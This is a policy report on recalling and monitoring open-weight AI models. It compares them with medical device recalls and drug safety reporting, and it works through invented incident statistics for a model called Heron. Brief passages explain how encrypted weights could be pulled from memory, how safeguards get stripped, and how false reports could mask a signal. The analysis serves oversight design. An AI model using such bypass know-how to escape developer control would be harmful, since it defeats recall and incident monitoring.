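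In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed 903 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA authorised between August 1995 and August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and the middle half of the recalls came 263 to 1,092 days after authorisation. The study ended in August 2024 and would have missed later recalls of recently authorised devices, so the eventual share is probably higher than 4.8% and the typical delay longer.

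Chen and colleagues found many more recalls, 162 among 878 devices. Part of the gap is probably because Chen and colleagues counted recalls while Ren and colleagues counted recalled devices, and a manufacturer can recall the same device several times. Software problems caused 46% of these recalls, compared with 9% of recalls for all devices that reached the market by the same route. A manufacturer can often fix a software fault by sending out an update, which counts as a recall under the American rule, so hospitals may keep using a device throughout its recall.

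Most of these recalls are voluntary, and the FDA rarely has to order one. Ren and colleagues also tested whether devices with less clinical evidence were more likely to be recalled. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 39% higher than devices with published studies. But the uncertainty range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high, so the study only weakly supports its conclusion that missing evidence is associated with more recalls.

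Even this system can be slow. Chen and colleagues cite the recall of Philips's sleep apnoea machines as one that took a long time to begin. One proposed improvement is to give every device a unique identifier so that manufacturers can trace it. This works for scanners because each one remains a single object. But exact copies of a weight file are indistinguishable, and an identifier attached to the file does not show how many copies exist or who has them.

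Delay also matters more when a product spreads by download. At its rate of three million downloads a month, gpt-oss-120b would be downloaded about 45 million times in 458 days. Many of those would be repeat or automated downloads, so far fewer people would have a copy. But OpenAI would have no customer list to help find them.

### Leaked weights

Suppose a thief had copied Fable 5's weights from Anthropic's servers a week before the June order and posted them online. Anthropic could have shut down its own service just as quickly, but the stolen copies would have kept working. It could not have withdrawn the weights from the market in any ordinary sense, because it had never supplied them to anyone.

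If Fable 5's weights had been stolen, the law would have helped more than it does after a deliberate release. Nobody with a stolen copy would have had a licence, so hosting platforms would have had a clear reason to remove the files, and reputable companies a clear reason not to run them. This might well have kept most people from getting the model. But it would not have retrieved the copies already made, and anyone with one could have used Fable 5 as an open-weight model. A developer's ability to withdraw a hosted model therefore depends on keeping the weights secure as well as on choosing not to release them.

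### Models too large to run at home

Even when compressed, Kimi K2.5 is far too large for an ordinary laptop's memory, so most people who want to use it need a company to run it for them. If a handful of companies run most of the copies in use and all agree to stop, the effect could be close to switching off a hosted model.

A model's size would probably not limit its use for long. Storing a large model is much easier than running it, and Kimi's two terabytes fit on an external drive that a private person can afford. Someone could keep the file until suitable computers became cheaper or compression improved. They could also rent powerful servers for a few hours, and the rental company might not know what they were running. Large businesses and governments can already run such models on their own machines. Size therefore delays wider use and mainly holds back people with little money, who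 are not necessarily the most likely to cause harm.

### Weights behind a lock

A developer could try to keep the ability to recall a model by encrypting its weights. Anyone could download the file, but they would need a key from the developer to use it. If each key worked for only a month, the developer could end all use within a month by refusing to issue new ones.

A computer must unscramble the weights before it can calculate with them, so on an ordinary machine a skilled owner can copy the unscrambled numbers out of memory and never need a key again. Users can also remove a check built into the software as easily as they can switch off a published filter. The lock would need a special chip that unscrambled the weights internally, hid them even from the machine's owner and stopped working when the key expired.

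Such a chip would have to resist every attack, because anyone who extracted the weights from one machine could publish them for everyone.

A file is not locked in this sense just because it suits one manufacturer's chips. NVIDIA's compressed version of Kimi uses a number format designed for NVIDIA's own hardware, but a programmer can read the numbers and convert them to another format.

If a lock did work, calling the release open would be misleading. The public could download a file but could not read the weights, train them further, merge them with another model or run them after the key expired. It would be closer to a hosted model that runs on the customer's own hardware. This would have an advantage over ordinary hosting, because users could keep their text on their own machines. But they would still depend on the developer, which could cut them off for commercial reasons or under government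 orders, and might stop issuing keys if it went bankrupt. Many people choose open weights to avoid that dependence.

A lock could be more useful as a temporary stage before open release. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged deployment, in which a developer gives partial access first, watches for unexpected uses and can still change its plans before publishing the weights. Encrypted weights could be one form of partial access, though the developer would see less than it does on its own servers if users' text stayed on their machines. The developer could stop renewing keys if a serious fault was found during the trial, but it would permanently lose that option once it published the unencrypted weights.

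## Reporting incidents when nobody operates the model centrally

A developer that has kept some power to stop a model still has to learn that something is wrong. Drug regulators learn of many rare harms from spontaneous reports, which people send unprompted when they suspect a harm. A few reports can be enough to change a product's label. FDA's *The Public's Stake in Adverse Event Reporting* describes how the agency revised the label of the antibiotic linezolid after receiving four reports of a serious bone marrow condition within four months of approving the drug in 2000. A single report of a patient paralysed after rib surgery led to a label change for a product used to stop bleeding, which turned out to swell and press on the spinal cord. These reports were useful because the people who sent them knew which product the patient had received, but someone harmed by an open-weight model often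 doesn't know which model was involved.

### From a doctor's suspicion to a world database

Suppose a man starts a new antibiotic and his blood count falls sharply two weeks later. His doctor suspects the drug and reports the case to the national regulator or the manufacturer. She does not have to be sure that the drug was the cause. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in effect since March 2026, treats an unsolicited report as a suspected reaction even if the sender says nothing about the cause.

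A valid report has four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a reaction. A person is "identifiable" if there is enough information to show that they exist. The patient's age or sex is enough, but a social media username alone is not. A claim that "twenty patients" fell ill does not qualify until someone can link a reaction to a particular patient. These rules help keep out rumours and stop staff counting the same case twice.

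In the United States, doctors and patients may report a drug reaction but do not have to, though some other countries require health professionals to report. A US manufacturer that receives a report must pass it on to FDA, whose *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* also covers packers, distributors and retailers named on the label. Under the European guideline, a company normally has 15 days to report a reaction that is serious and not listed on the product's label. Serious reactions include those that kill patients, put them in hospital or cause birth defects. The 15 days start as soon as any of the company's employees or contractors has the four elements of a valid report.

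Staff then code the reaction in MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* describes its five levels, which run from very specific terms up to whole organ systems. A search for blood disorders will therefore find the man's case whatever words his doctor used. Her original wording also stays in the report.

The man may have sent in a report himself, and the hospital may have told both the company and the regulator. Staff look for cases with similar details and link them. *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, excluded 667,322 suspected duplicates from 33.2 million reports, or about 2%. The true share may be higher, because software can miss a match when two reports of one case differ too much.

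A medical reviewer also considers whether the timing fits, whether tests support the diagnosis and whether something else could explain the illness. It often remains uncertain whether the drug caused the illness, but the report still counts. The national centre then sends it to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which held over 38 million reports in March 2024. According to *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients*, each record can include the patient's age and sex, the dates and outcome of the reaction, and when and why the patient took the drug.

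### Most reactions never reach the regulator

All this work begins only if somebody sends a report, and usually nobody does. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported to the official system. The median share left unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. Doctors were somewhat better at reporting serious reactions, with a median of 85% unreported across 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

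The wide range in the share of reactions that go unreported makes it hard to correct for the missing reports. If 94% go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions. At 82% it represents fewer than six, and at 98% it represents 50. A regulator with 100 reports therefore cannot tell whether about 560 patients had the reaction or 5,000.

García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies of why professionals don't report these reactions. Ignorance came up in 86% of the studies, since many respondents did not know where to report, what qualified or how to recognise a reaction. Lack of time or interest came up in 85%, and fear of looking foolish for reporting only a suspicion came up in 45%. These are percentages of studies. In the studies that mentioned ignorance, an average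 of 38% of respondents gave it as a reason. Training sessions raised the number of reports, but the effect faded, so health services have to repeat them.

Doctors still fail to report most adverse drug reactions, despite official forms, professional training and decades of reminders. Most users of AI models have none of these, so there is little reason to expect them to report incidents more reliably.

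### The four elements for an open-weight model

The reporter is the easiest element of an incident report to supply, because anyone can notice a bad answer. However, a home user has no equivalent of the doctor or pharmacist who may report on a patient's behalf.

A report needs to identify the person or organisation harmed, instead of a patient, and that person or organisation may never have used the model. Some harms have no particular victim. For example, flooding a public consultation with thousands of machine-written comments harms many people slightly. A strict copy of the drug rule would exclude such a report because it could not identify a victim.

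Incident reports also need shared terms for harms, and AI has no accepted equivalent of MedDRA. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) cite a complaint that even "AI incident" lacks a clear definition. Their report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It records the problems practitioners raise but doesn't measure how common they are.

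The product is the hardest element to identify. A complaint about "Kimi" could concern Moonshot AI's original weights, NVIDIA's compressed version or a version that an unknown user uploaded. Drug companies have a milder version of this problem, because medical journals sometimes name a drug's active substance but not its brand. Under the European guideline, a company that sells the substance must presume that the product was its own unless it can rule this out, for instance from the country or the batch number. It then notes in its report that the brand is unknown. Several companies may report the same case as a result, but they don't discard it because the brand name is missing.

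A similar rule for AI would require Moonshot to accept the complaint about "Kimi" without proof that the user had the original weights. This would help collect reports, but it would be a poor way to assign blame, because further training may have given a derivative a fault that the original never had. Two brands of a medicine, by contrast, contain the same active substance.

Investigators of an AI incident can rerun the prompt that led to it, as testers do before release, but only if the report identifies the weights file and someone saved the prompt.

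### Accidents and misuse

How much a report can contain depends on whether the harm was an accident or misuse. In an accident, the model harms its user or someone the user was trying to help, and the user may well know which model was involved. In misuse, the user causes the harm on purpose, and the victim seldom knows which model was used.

In a hypothetical case, a mother asks a free medicines app how much liquid painkiller to give her son. The app runs a compressed open-weight model on her phone, with no internet connection. It tells her to give 50 millilitres instead of the correct five, and the boy spends a night in hospital. She still has the conversation, and the app's settings page lists the model. A hospital pharmacist submits a report containing all four elements: the boy, the pharmacist, the app and the overdose.

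An investigator can now look for the cause by getting the exact file from the app's maker and testing the mother's question a hundred times on both that compressed model and the uncompressed original. If the compressed model gives the tenfold dose eight times and the original never does, compression probably caused the error. If both make the mistake equally often, the original is probably at fault, and every other app that uses it may have the same problem. If neither makes it, she should check the app's own instructions to the model or what the mother typed.

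Suppose an accounts clerk receives a fluent email, apparently from her director, and follows its instructions to pay €40,000 to a new supplier, which turns out not to exist. She reports the fraud and mentions that the police think a language model wrote the email. Her report includes a reporter, a victim and a loss, but no product, and nobody can be sure that the writer used AI. Under the drug rules this would not be a valid report, however honest and careful she was. A hosted service can mark its output so that others can recognise it later, but Tse and colleagues point out that people who run weights locally can leave the marks out.

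The person who knows which model wrote the email has a strong reason not to report it. Medicine has few cases like this. The European guideline lists abuse and misuse among the things a company should record, but the person who misuses a drug is usually the one it harms, and will often see a doctor as a result.

Good evidence about misuse tends to come late, from investigators. If police seize a fraudster's laptop, they may find the weights on it and can then identify the model more precisely than most accident victims can. Investigators can also learn which kind of model criminals favour without tracing the model used in each case. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Such a finding can guide policy, but it does not show which developer's model produced a given picture.

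A reporting system that relies on users and victims will mostly receive reports of accidents. If an open-weight model has many accident reports and no misuse reports, that is very weak evidence that people rarely misuse it.

### Where people can report now

Rao and colleagues list three public databases that already collect AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, which they credit to the non-profit Partnership on AI; the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD); and the AI Incident Tracker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each applies its own criteria, so an event may count as an incident in one database but not in another, and adding or comparing their totals would mean little.

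One participant in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Journalists find cases that no company would volunteer, and they often check the facts. But newspapers choose stories that will interest readers, so they will cover a lawsuit over a death but may miss a thousand wrong answers about painkillers. Reporters also have little reason to record which compressed version of a model an app was running, so an incident entry based on their articles will rarely identify the model file. People also report a danger more once it becomes well known, which drug-safety staff call stimulated reporting. This happened with rofecoxib.

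Another kind of report describes a flaw in the model, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. Shayne Longpre and colleagues have proposed a system for such flaw reports, which suits open weights well because researchers have the model file. A researcher who finds that a model gives doses ten times too high can state the exact version and include a question that reproduces the mistake. A flaw report doesn't require that anyone was harmed, so it cannot show whether the flaw has harmed people, or how many. Medicine also records some mistakes that hurt nobody. In some places a company must report a medication error that someone caught in time, and the European guideline then waives the requirement for a patient.

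It is unclear where to report flaws in openly released models. Rao and colleagues quote Longpre and colleagues on the lack of a central body to receive such reports and of any way to coordinate a response. One workshop participant did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security vulnerability. A researcher who finds a flaw in a hosted model can at least report it to the company that runs it. A flaw in Kimi's original weights could affect Moonshot, NVIDIA, Fireworks AI and Cursor, and a researcher who tells only Moonshot cannot be sure the others will hear of it.

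A company that runs a model may also withhold what it sees from the developer, and Rao and colleagues cite several reasons. Its logs can contain personal data that it cannot share without consent, and it may have promised its business customers confidentiality. Even the times and details in an incident report can help an outsider identify the user. A drug report can protect a patient by giving only an age and sex, but the most useful evidence in an AI report is often the conversation itself, which may be full of private details.

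### What European law asks of developers

According to Tse and colleagues, the EU AI Act's Code of Practice requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and report serious incidents, even when the models are openly licensed. Systemic risk is a category for the most capable models. Under the Act, an incident is serious if an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, among other grounds. The invented overdose might qualify, depending on how ill the boy became.

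The duty can also pass to someone who modifies the model, because they become the provider of a general-purpose model themselves if their changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. NVIDIA's compression of Kimi K2.5 probably doesn't meet this test, because its purpose is to keep the model's behaviour much the same. Cursor's long additional training is more likely to meet it. Removing a model's safeguards might well change its systemic risk, but someone who publishes the result anonymously is unlikely to file incident reports.

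Moonshot cannot reasonably be expected to report an overdose linked to its model when the model runs on a phone the company cannot monitor. Drug rules offer a workable way to divide responsibility in such cases. The European Medicines Agency expects a drug company to regularly check its own websites and other platforms it controls for reports of harm, but not to search everyone else's. If an employee comes across an account of a drug reaction while reading an outside website for some other reason, the company must still collect it and assess whether to report it.

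Applying this to open weights would make Moonshot responsible for complaints on its own service, in its support inbox and in the discussions it runs about the model. It would also have to act on anything it learned elsewhere. Moonshot could write reporting into its commercial agreements with companies that run Kimi, but it has no such agreement with a person who simply downloads the file. Drug companies' agreements with partners already specify who passes on safety information and how quickly, and the licence holder remains responsible for meeting the deadline.

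A reporting duty based on what a company knows rewards companies for not looking for incidents. Some drug regulators address this partly by requiring companies to search the medical literature regularly. AI regulators could require a developer to check the main incident databases and the discussion pages of its most popular derivatives once a month. Tse and colleagues also suggest that developers study how people abuse comparable hosted models, examine publicly available derivatives and share warnings with one another. These methods can reveal a type of misuse even when nobody can count the cases.

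Even with these measures, a developer would miss most of what happens offline. Regulators should therefore take a report of no serious incidents to mean only that the developer has not learned of any.

### A minimum report for open weights

Most of these gaps concern the product, so a report on an open-weight model should keep the drug form's fields for the reporter and the victim but describe the product in more detail. It could add seven fields, which the table fills in for the two invented cases as they stand on the day of the report.

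| Field | Overdose | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Named on the app's settings page | Unknown |
| Derivative | Compressed version made by the app's developer | Unknown |
| File hash | Supplied by the app's developer | Unknown |
| Where it ran | On the mother's phone, offline | Unknown |
| Safeguards present | Instruction to refer dose questions to a pharmacist; no filter | Unknown |
| Harm | Tenfold dose; child in hospital for one night | Loss of €40,000 |
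| Confidence in the attribution | High: saved conversation and known file | Low: police suspicion from the style of the email |

The hash is a short code computed from the contents of a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single weight almost certainly produces a different one. The hash serves as a batch number and would also help staff find duplicates. Most users will never see it, but the company that built the app or ran the model can look it up. A hash cannot show that two altered files came from the same original, so the form also has fields for the base model and the derivative.

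An investigator can use the entry on where the model ran to identify who may have logs. The entry on safeguards helps the investigator determine whether the model failed with its protections working or after somebody had removed them. A developer would respond quite differently to these two cases, and the statement "the model gave dangerous advice" does not distinguish them on its own.

The confidence entry should cover only which model was involved. The mother may be certain which app answered her but wrong about why her son fell ill, for example if his grandmother had already given him a dose. A reviewer should judge the cause separately, as drug-safety staff do, because a well-documented model name could otherwise make a weak case look strong.

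Every product field should accept "unknown" as an answer. Drug regulators can require a named product because patients usually have the packet. If an AI incident database did the same, it would include an overdose linked to a known model but leave out a fraud committed with an unknown one. Over time, readers would get the impression that open-weight models cause accidents but hardly any crime. Reports that don't name a model can't be used to compare models, but they can still show that a kind of fraud is spreading.

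Incident reports can also improve with time. In drug safety, new medical information about a case leads to a follow-up report with a new deadline. Similarly, if police find model weights on a fraudster's laptop six months after a clerk reports the fraud, they can add the file's hash to the clerk's report. Staff who handle the reports can then search all their other cases for the same file.

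## Finding a signal in incident reports

Staff can search incident reports for the hash of a model they already suspect. It is harder to notice that a model nobody suspects keeps appearing in reports of the same harm. Drug-safety staff call such a pattern a signal, meaning information that suggests a new link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to justify an investigation. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) uses almost 40 million reports from VigiBase. That is too many to read, so drug-safety staff have a computer pick out the pairs of drug and reaction that deserve a closer look.

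The standard method, disproportionality analysis, tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on the others. It is attractive for open-weight models because it works without knowing how many people use the product, but the reports do have to name the product.

### The two-by-two table

To test one product against one kind of event, an analyst sorts all the reports in the database into four groups.

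| | The event | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| The product | *a* | *b* |
| Other products | *c* | *d* |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the event's share of the reports on the product, divided by its share of the reports on everything else:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

Under a common rule, the pair counts as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases and a statistic called chi-squared is at least 4. To calculate chi-squared, the analyst works out how many reports each group would contain if the product and the event were unrelated. For each group, she squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers and divides the result by the expected number. She then adds up the four results. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in twenty, so a search through thousands of drugs and reactions will turn up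 many flukes. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, applies the common rule but adds a correction for the number of pairs tested.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*) = *ad*/*bc*

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is close to the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) when the event makes up a small part of the reports. According to *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression of neuroleptic malignant syndrome*, the Dutch monitoring centre uses the ROR and the European Medicines Agency uses the PRR. An ROR usually counts as a signal if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 1.

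The information component (IC), which Fusaroli and colleagues use, starts from the number of cases one would expect if the product and the event were unrelated. With *N* reports in total:

*E* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)/*N*, and IC = log₂[(*a* + ½)/(*E* + ½)]

An IC of 0 means that the count matches the expectation, 1 means roughly double and 2 roughly four times. The added halves keep very small numbers from inflating the IC. If one report arrives when 0.01 were expected, the raw ratio is 100, but the halves reduce it to about 3. They make almost no difference with hundreds of cases. The pair counts as a signal if the lower end of the IC's 95% range is above 0.

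*A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a more elaborate way to handle small counts, the gamma-Poisson shrinker. This empirical Bayes method first uses the whole database to learn which ratios are typical, allowing for two groups of pairs, those with a real link and those without. The estimate for each pair then combines its own count with the general pattern. If a pair has only two reports, its estimate stays close to the general pattern, while an estimate based on 200 reports depends mostly on the pair's own data. Such methods give fewer false alarms in small samples but may detect a real signal later, as *Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine* notes.

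### An invented example

In an invented example, an AI incident database holds 2,000 reports, and 100 of them concern an open-weight model called Heron. Of those 100, 20 describe invoice fraud of the kind the accounts clerk reported. Among the 1,900 reports on other models, 95 describe the same kind of fraud. We assume for now that every report names the right model.

- PRR = (20/100) ÷ (95/1,900) = 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4.0
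- ROR = (20 × 1,805) ÷ (80 × 95) = 4.75
- *E* = 100 × 115 ÷ 2,000 = 5.75, so IC = log₂(20.5/6.25), or about 1.7
- Chi-squared is about 39

Heron easily meets the common rule. The 95% range for the PRR is 2.6 to 6.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An analyst would next read the 20 reports to see what they have in common.

### One model under ten names

Now suppose the same 100 reports name ten derivatives of Heron, with ten reports on each, including two cases of invoice fraud. The PRR for each derivative is about 3.5, slightly lower than before because the other nine derivatives are now in the comparison group. But two cases are too few for the three-case rule, and chi-squared is 3.8, just under the threshold, so an analyst who searches for each derivative separately finds no signal.

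Drug-safety staff avoid this problem by counting reports for every brand of a medicine under its active ingredient. AI incident staff could likewise group reports by base model, which would restore the PRR of 4.0.

A signal can also be split across different names for related harms. Fusaroli and colleagues looked for "respiratory tract infection" in reports on tisagenlecleucel, a cancer treatment that can weaken the immune system. They found three reports, compared with an expected two. When they included related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis, they found 109, compared with an expected 83. When they included infections of every kind, they found 659, compared with an expected 304.

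Grouping can also hide a problem that affects only one member of the group. Suppose one derivative of Heron is faulty and five of its ten reports involve invoice fraud, compared with four of the 90 reports for the other nine derivatives combined. The pooled PRR is only 1.8, below the threshold, although the PRR for the faulty derivative alone is about 10. Fusaroli and colleagues give a comparable case from medicine. The antibiotic ceftriaxone had fewer reports of hepatitis than expected overall, but among patients over 85 it had 31 against an expected 13. Analysts should therefore search both by base model and by derivative.

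### When the missing names are not random

A more serious problem arises when reports of one harm, such as fraud, are less likely to name the model than reports of other harms. Suppose 80% of the fraud reports about Heron omit its name, but only 20% of the other reports about it do. If the database staff file the reports that omit the name with those on other models, 16 frauds and 16 other incidents move into the comparison group, and Heron's PRR falls to about 1.0.

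| Invented case | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | PRR | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every report names Heron | 20 | 80 | 95 | 1,805 | 4.0 | 39 |
| One of ten derivatives | 2 | 8 | 113 | 1,877 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Name lost from 80% of fraud reports and 20% of others | 4 | 64 | 111 | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Name lost from 80% of all Heron reports | 4 | 16 | 111 | 1,869 | 3.6 | 7.6 |

The last row shows that missing names do limited damage if they are missing from fraud reports and other reports at the same rate. Heron would lose 80 of its 100 reports and still meet the common rule. The method fails when names are missing more often from fraud reports than from other reports.

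Grouping by base model doesn't help here, because a report that names no derivative can't be traced to a base model. Leaving those reports out of the calculation doesn't help much either, since it raises the PRR only to about 1.2. Treating "unknown model" as a separate product is more informative. In this example its PRR for invoice fraud is about 10, so investigators would know that one or more unidentified models may be behind many of the frauds. They would still need evidence from outside the reports to connect any of the frauds to Heron.

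The AI Incident Database already does something similar when it lists incidents under the generic name *Deepfake technology developers* instead of a specific developer's name. These incidents include fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey school, North Korean workers using false identities to get jobs, and a cookware scam with a fake Taylor Swift. They may well involve different tools, so a PRR for this "developer" would reveal little about any one tool.

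### Publicity, lawsuits and false reports

Publicity can create a signal where there is no harm. Before 1999, VigiBase had a single report linking autism to the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. In 1999 the number rose to 42, against an expected 0.4. Fusaroli and colleagues attribute the jump to a fraudulent, now retracted paper and the attention it received. Reports of autism after other vaccines also became disproportionately common. A sensational story about one AI model could have the same effect, so analysts should check whether a ratio rose suddenly after news coverage.

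Publicity about one product can also hide a real signal for another, an effect called masking. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a known cause of a severe form of muscle breakdown and account for 43% of VigiBase's reports of it. Those reports raise the number of cases an analyst expects for every other drug. A signal linking the antidepressant venlafaxine to muscle breakdown appeared only in 2010, but when Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, it appeared in 2003.

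Heron's signal could disappear in the same way. If a lawsuit against a famous hosted chatbot prompted 300 new reports of invoice fraud involving that chatbot, Heron's PRR would fall from 4.0 to 1.1, although nothing about Heron had changed. Analysts can correct for this by repeating the search without the product that dominates the reports.

Duplicates matter most when counts are low. One duplicate fraud report would make a Heron derivative with two cases appear to have three, enough to pass all three parts of the common rule. Databases that collect news stories are especially prone to duplicates. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD's monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases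 remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

Even reports about different people may not be independent. VigiBase has 886 reports of anhedonia, a loss of the ability to feel pleasure, in patients who took the cancer drug docetaxel, against an expected 101. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% of those listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss and emotional distress. Fusaroli and colleagues suspect they came from a single lawsuit. Excluding reports of this type left 67 cases, against an expected 97.

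People could also send false reports deliberately. If a model had an average record of five invoice frauds in 100 reports, a rival that filed ten false reports of fraud would raise the model's PRR from 1.0 to 2.7, enough for a signal. Heron's developer could hide a real signal by filing 120 trivial complaints about its own model, which would reduce the PRR from 4.0 to 1.8. The docetaxel reports were easy to spot because they were so alike, but anyone with a language model can now write a hundred reports that look different. Staff could check a sample of reports with the people who sent them and look for bursts of reports from one source.

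A few contributors can also shape a database without being dishonest. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Their interests and reading habits will affect which products and harms appear together.

### Why unusual harms are easier to find

If fraud of all kinds makes up 30% of the reports on other models, a model needs fraud in 60% of its own reports to reach a PRR of 2. A model with 30 fraud reports out of 100 that receives 20 more would have a PRR of only about 1.4. For a harm that makes up one report in 1,000 elsewhere, three cases in 100 reports give a PRR of 30, so the search would detect those three cases but miss the 20 additional fraud reports. Doctors had the same difficulty when they noticed thalidomide's rare injuries but not rofecoxib's heart attacks, because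 heart attacks are common anyway.

Disproportionality analysis also compares models only with one another. If every capable open-weight model made fraud easier to the same degree, the number of fraud reports could triple while every model's PRR stayed near 1.

Narrower categories can reveal signals that broad ones miss. Fusaroli and colleagues found no signal for nerve damage in general with efalizumab, a drug since withdrawn, but two specific nerve disorders stood out, one with ten reports against an expected two. Similarly, fraud using a cloned voice might stand out even if fraud in general does not. But each narrow category contains fewer cases, and victims may not know enough to choose the right one.

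For common harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run AI systems, but these may not be enough for deliberate attacks. They could not determine whether deepfake scams and AI-assisted cyberattacks were becoming more harmful relative to people's exposure to them, partly because failed attacks often go unreported.

### What a high ratio means

Heron's PRR of 4.0 depends partly on how many other complaints Heron attracts, so it doesn't mean that Heron is four times as likely as other models to be used for fraud. If its developer fixed half of the other problems, so that *b* fell from 80 to 40, the PRR would rise to 6.7 with no change in fraud. To estimate the rate of fraud, an analyst would need to know how much people use the model.

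A high reporting ratio doesn't prove that a drug caused the reported condition. VigiBase has 1,707 reports of hereditary angioedema, a swelling disorder, in patients taking lanadelumab, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. But doctors prescribe lanadelumab only for that disorder, so the reports mostly reflect why patients were taking the drug. *Systematic analysis of echinocandin-associated adverse reactions using the FAERS database* likewise reports a proportional reporting ratio of about 89 for infection with the mould *Aspergillus* in patients on caspofungin, which doctors use to treat such infections.

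Medical errors will make up a large share of the reports about a model that hospitals use for medical questions, even if it makes fewer of them than a general chatbot would. A fairer test compares it with other medical models. Changing the comparison can reverse the result, as it does for insulin. In VigiBase as a whole, insulin has more reports of stroke than expected (167 against 114), but diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that mention diabetes, insulin has fewer reports of stroke than expected (81 against 166).

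A low ratio doesn't show that a product is safe, either. Reports of sensitivity to sunlight are no more common than expected for the asthma drug montelukast, but the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, identified a signal in 2009 from 16 good case reports. In four of them the reaction went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it came back when the patient started again. For open-weight models, staff can check a report by rerunning the prompt. A handful of detailed reports that they can reproduce may be better evidence than a large ratio.

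### How well the method works for drugs

*Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* (Candore, Juhlin and colleagues, 2015) tested 15 versions of disproportionality analysis on 220 products in seven databases and checked the results against a list of known reactions. No version was best everywhere, and the choice between statistics such as the PRR and the ROR made little difference to achievable performance. The choice of threshold mattered much more. A lower threshold finds more of the real reactions but gives staff more false alarms to investigate, so the right setting depends partly on how many staff there are.

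*Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* gives results for disproportionality analysis on drug reactions that take a long time to appear. The method found between 60% and 87% of the known reactions, depending on the number of reports and the delay before the reaction, and at least 93% of its signals were correct. The share of correct signals would probably be lower in routine screening, because it depends on how many of the tested drug-event pairs are real reactions, and in routine screening most are likely not to be.

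According to *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, these methods can detect signals years earlier than manual review, though European screening with the PRR also produces many statistical findings that people must check. The method can also detect signals late, as it did for rofecoxib.

Candore and colleagues also found that the share of signals that are correct falls as a product gets older. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* attributes this partly to more varied patients and uses, and to changes in reporting after publicity or official warnings. Open-weight models could reach this stage quickly, since people start modifying them and finding new uses within days of release.

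We can't assume the drug results apply to AI. Performance differs so much between databases that Candore and colleagues recommend measuring it on each one. Measuring it for AI would require a list of model-harm pairs, some known to be linked and others known to be unrelated. Researchers could start the list with faults they have reproduced on the original weights, but it would contain few cases of misuse.

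### Trying it on AI incidents

No published analysis appears to have applied the proportional reporting ratio or the reporting odds ratio to AI incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage.

Many existing studies count incidents without comparing products. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), for example, counts types of harm and failure in 1,331 incidents involving children but tests no hypotheses. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) comes closer to such a comparison because it examines whether particular kinds of output, such as text or images, are more often associated with particular harms. An analyst could put that data in a two-by-two table, with the kind of output in place of the product.

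The main obstacle to analysing incidents by individual model is how databases record the product. The AI Incident Database fields listed in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* include the system's developer and deployer, but not the model or its version. AIAAIC, a separate database, records the system's name, but that may be the name of an app. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 incidents, and its main analysis links each one to the system's provider and deployer but not to the company that made the underlying model. An analyst studying an open-weight model often needs that last link.

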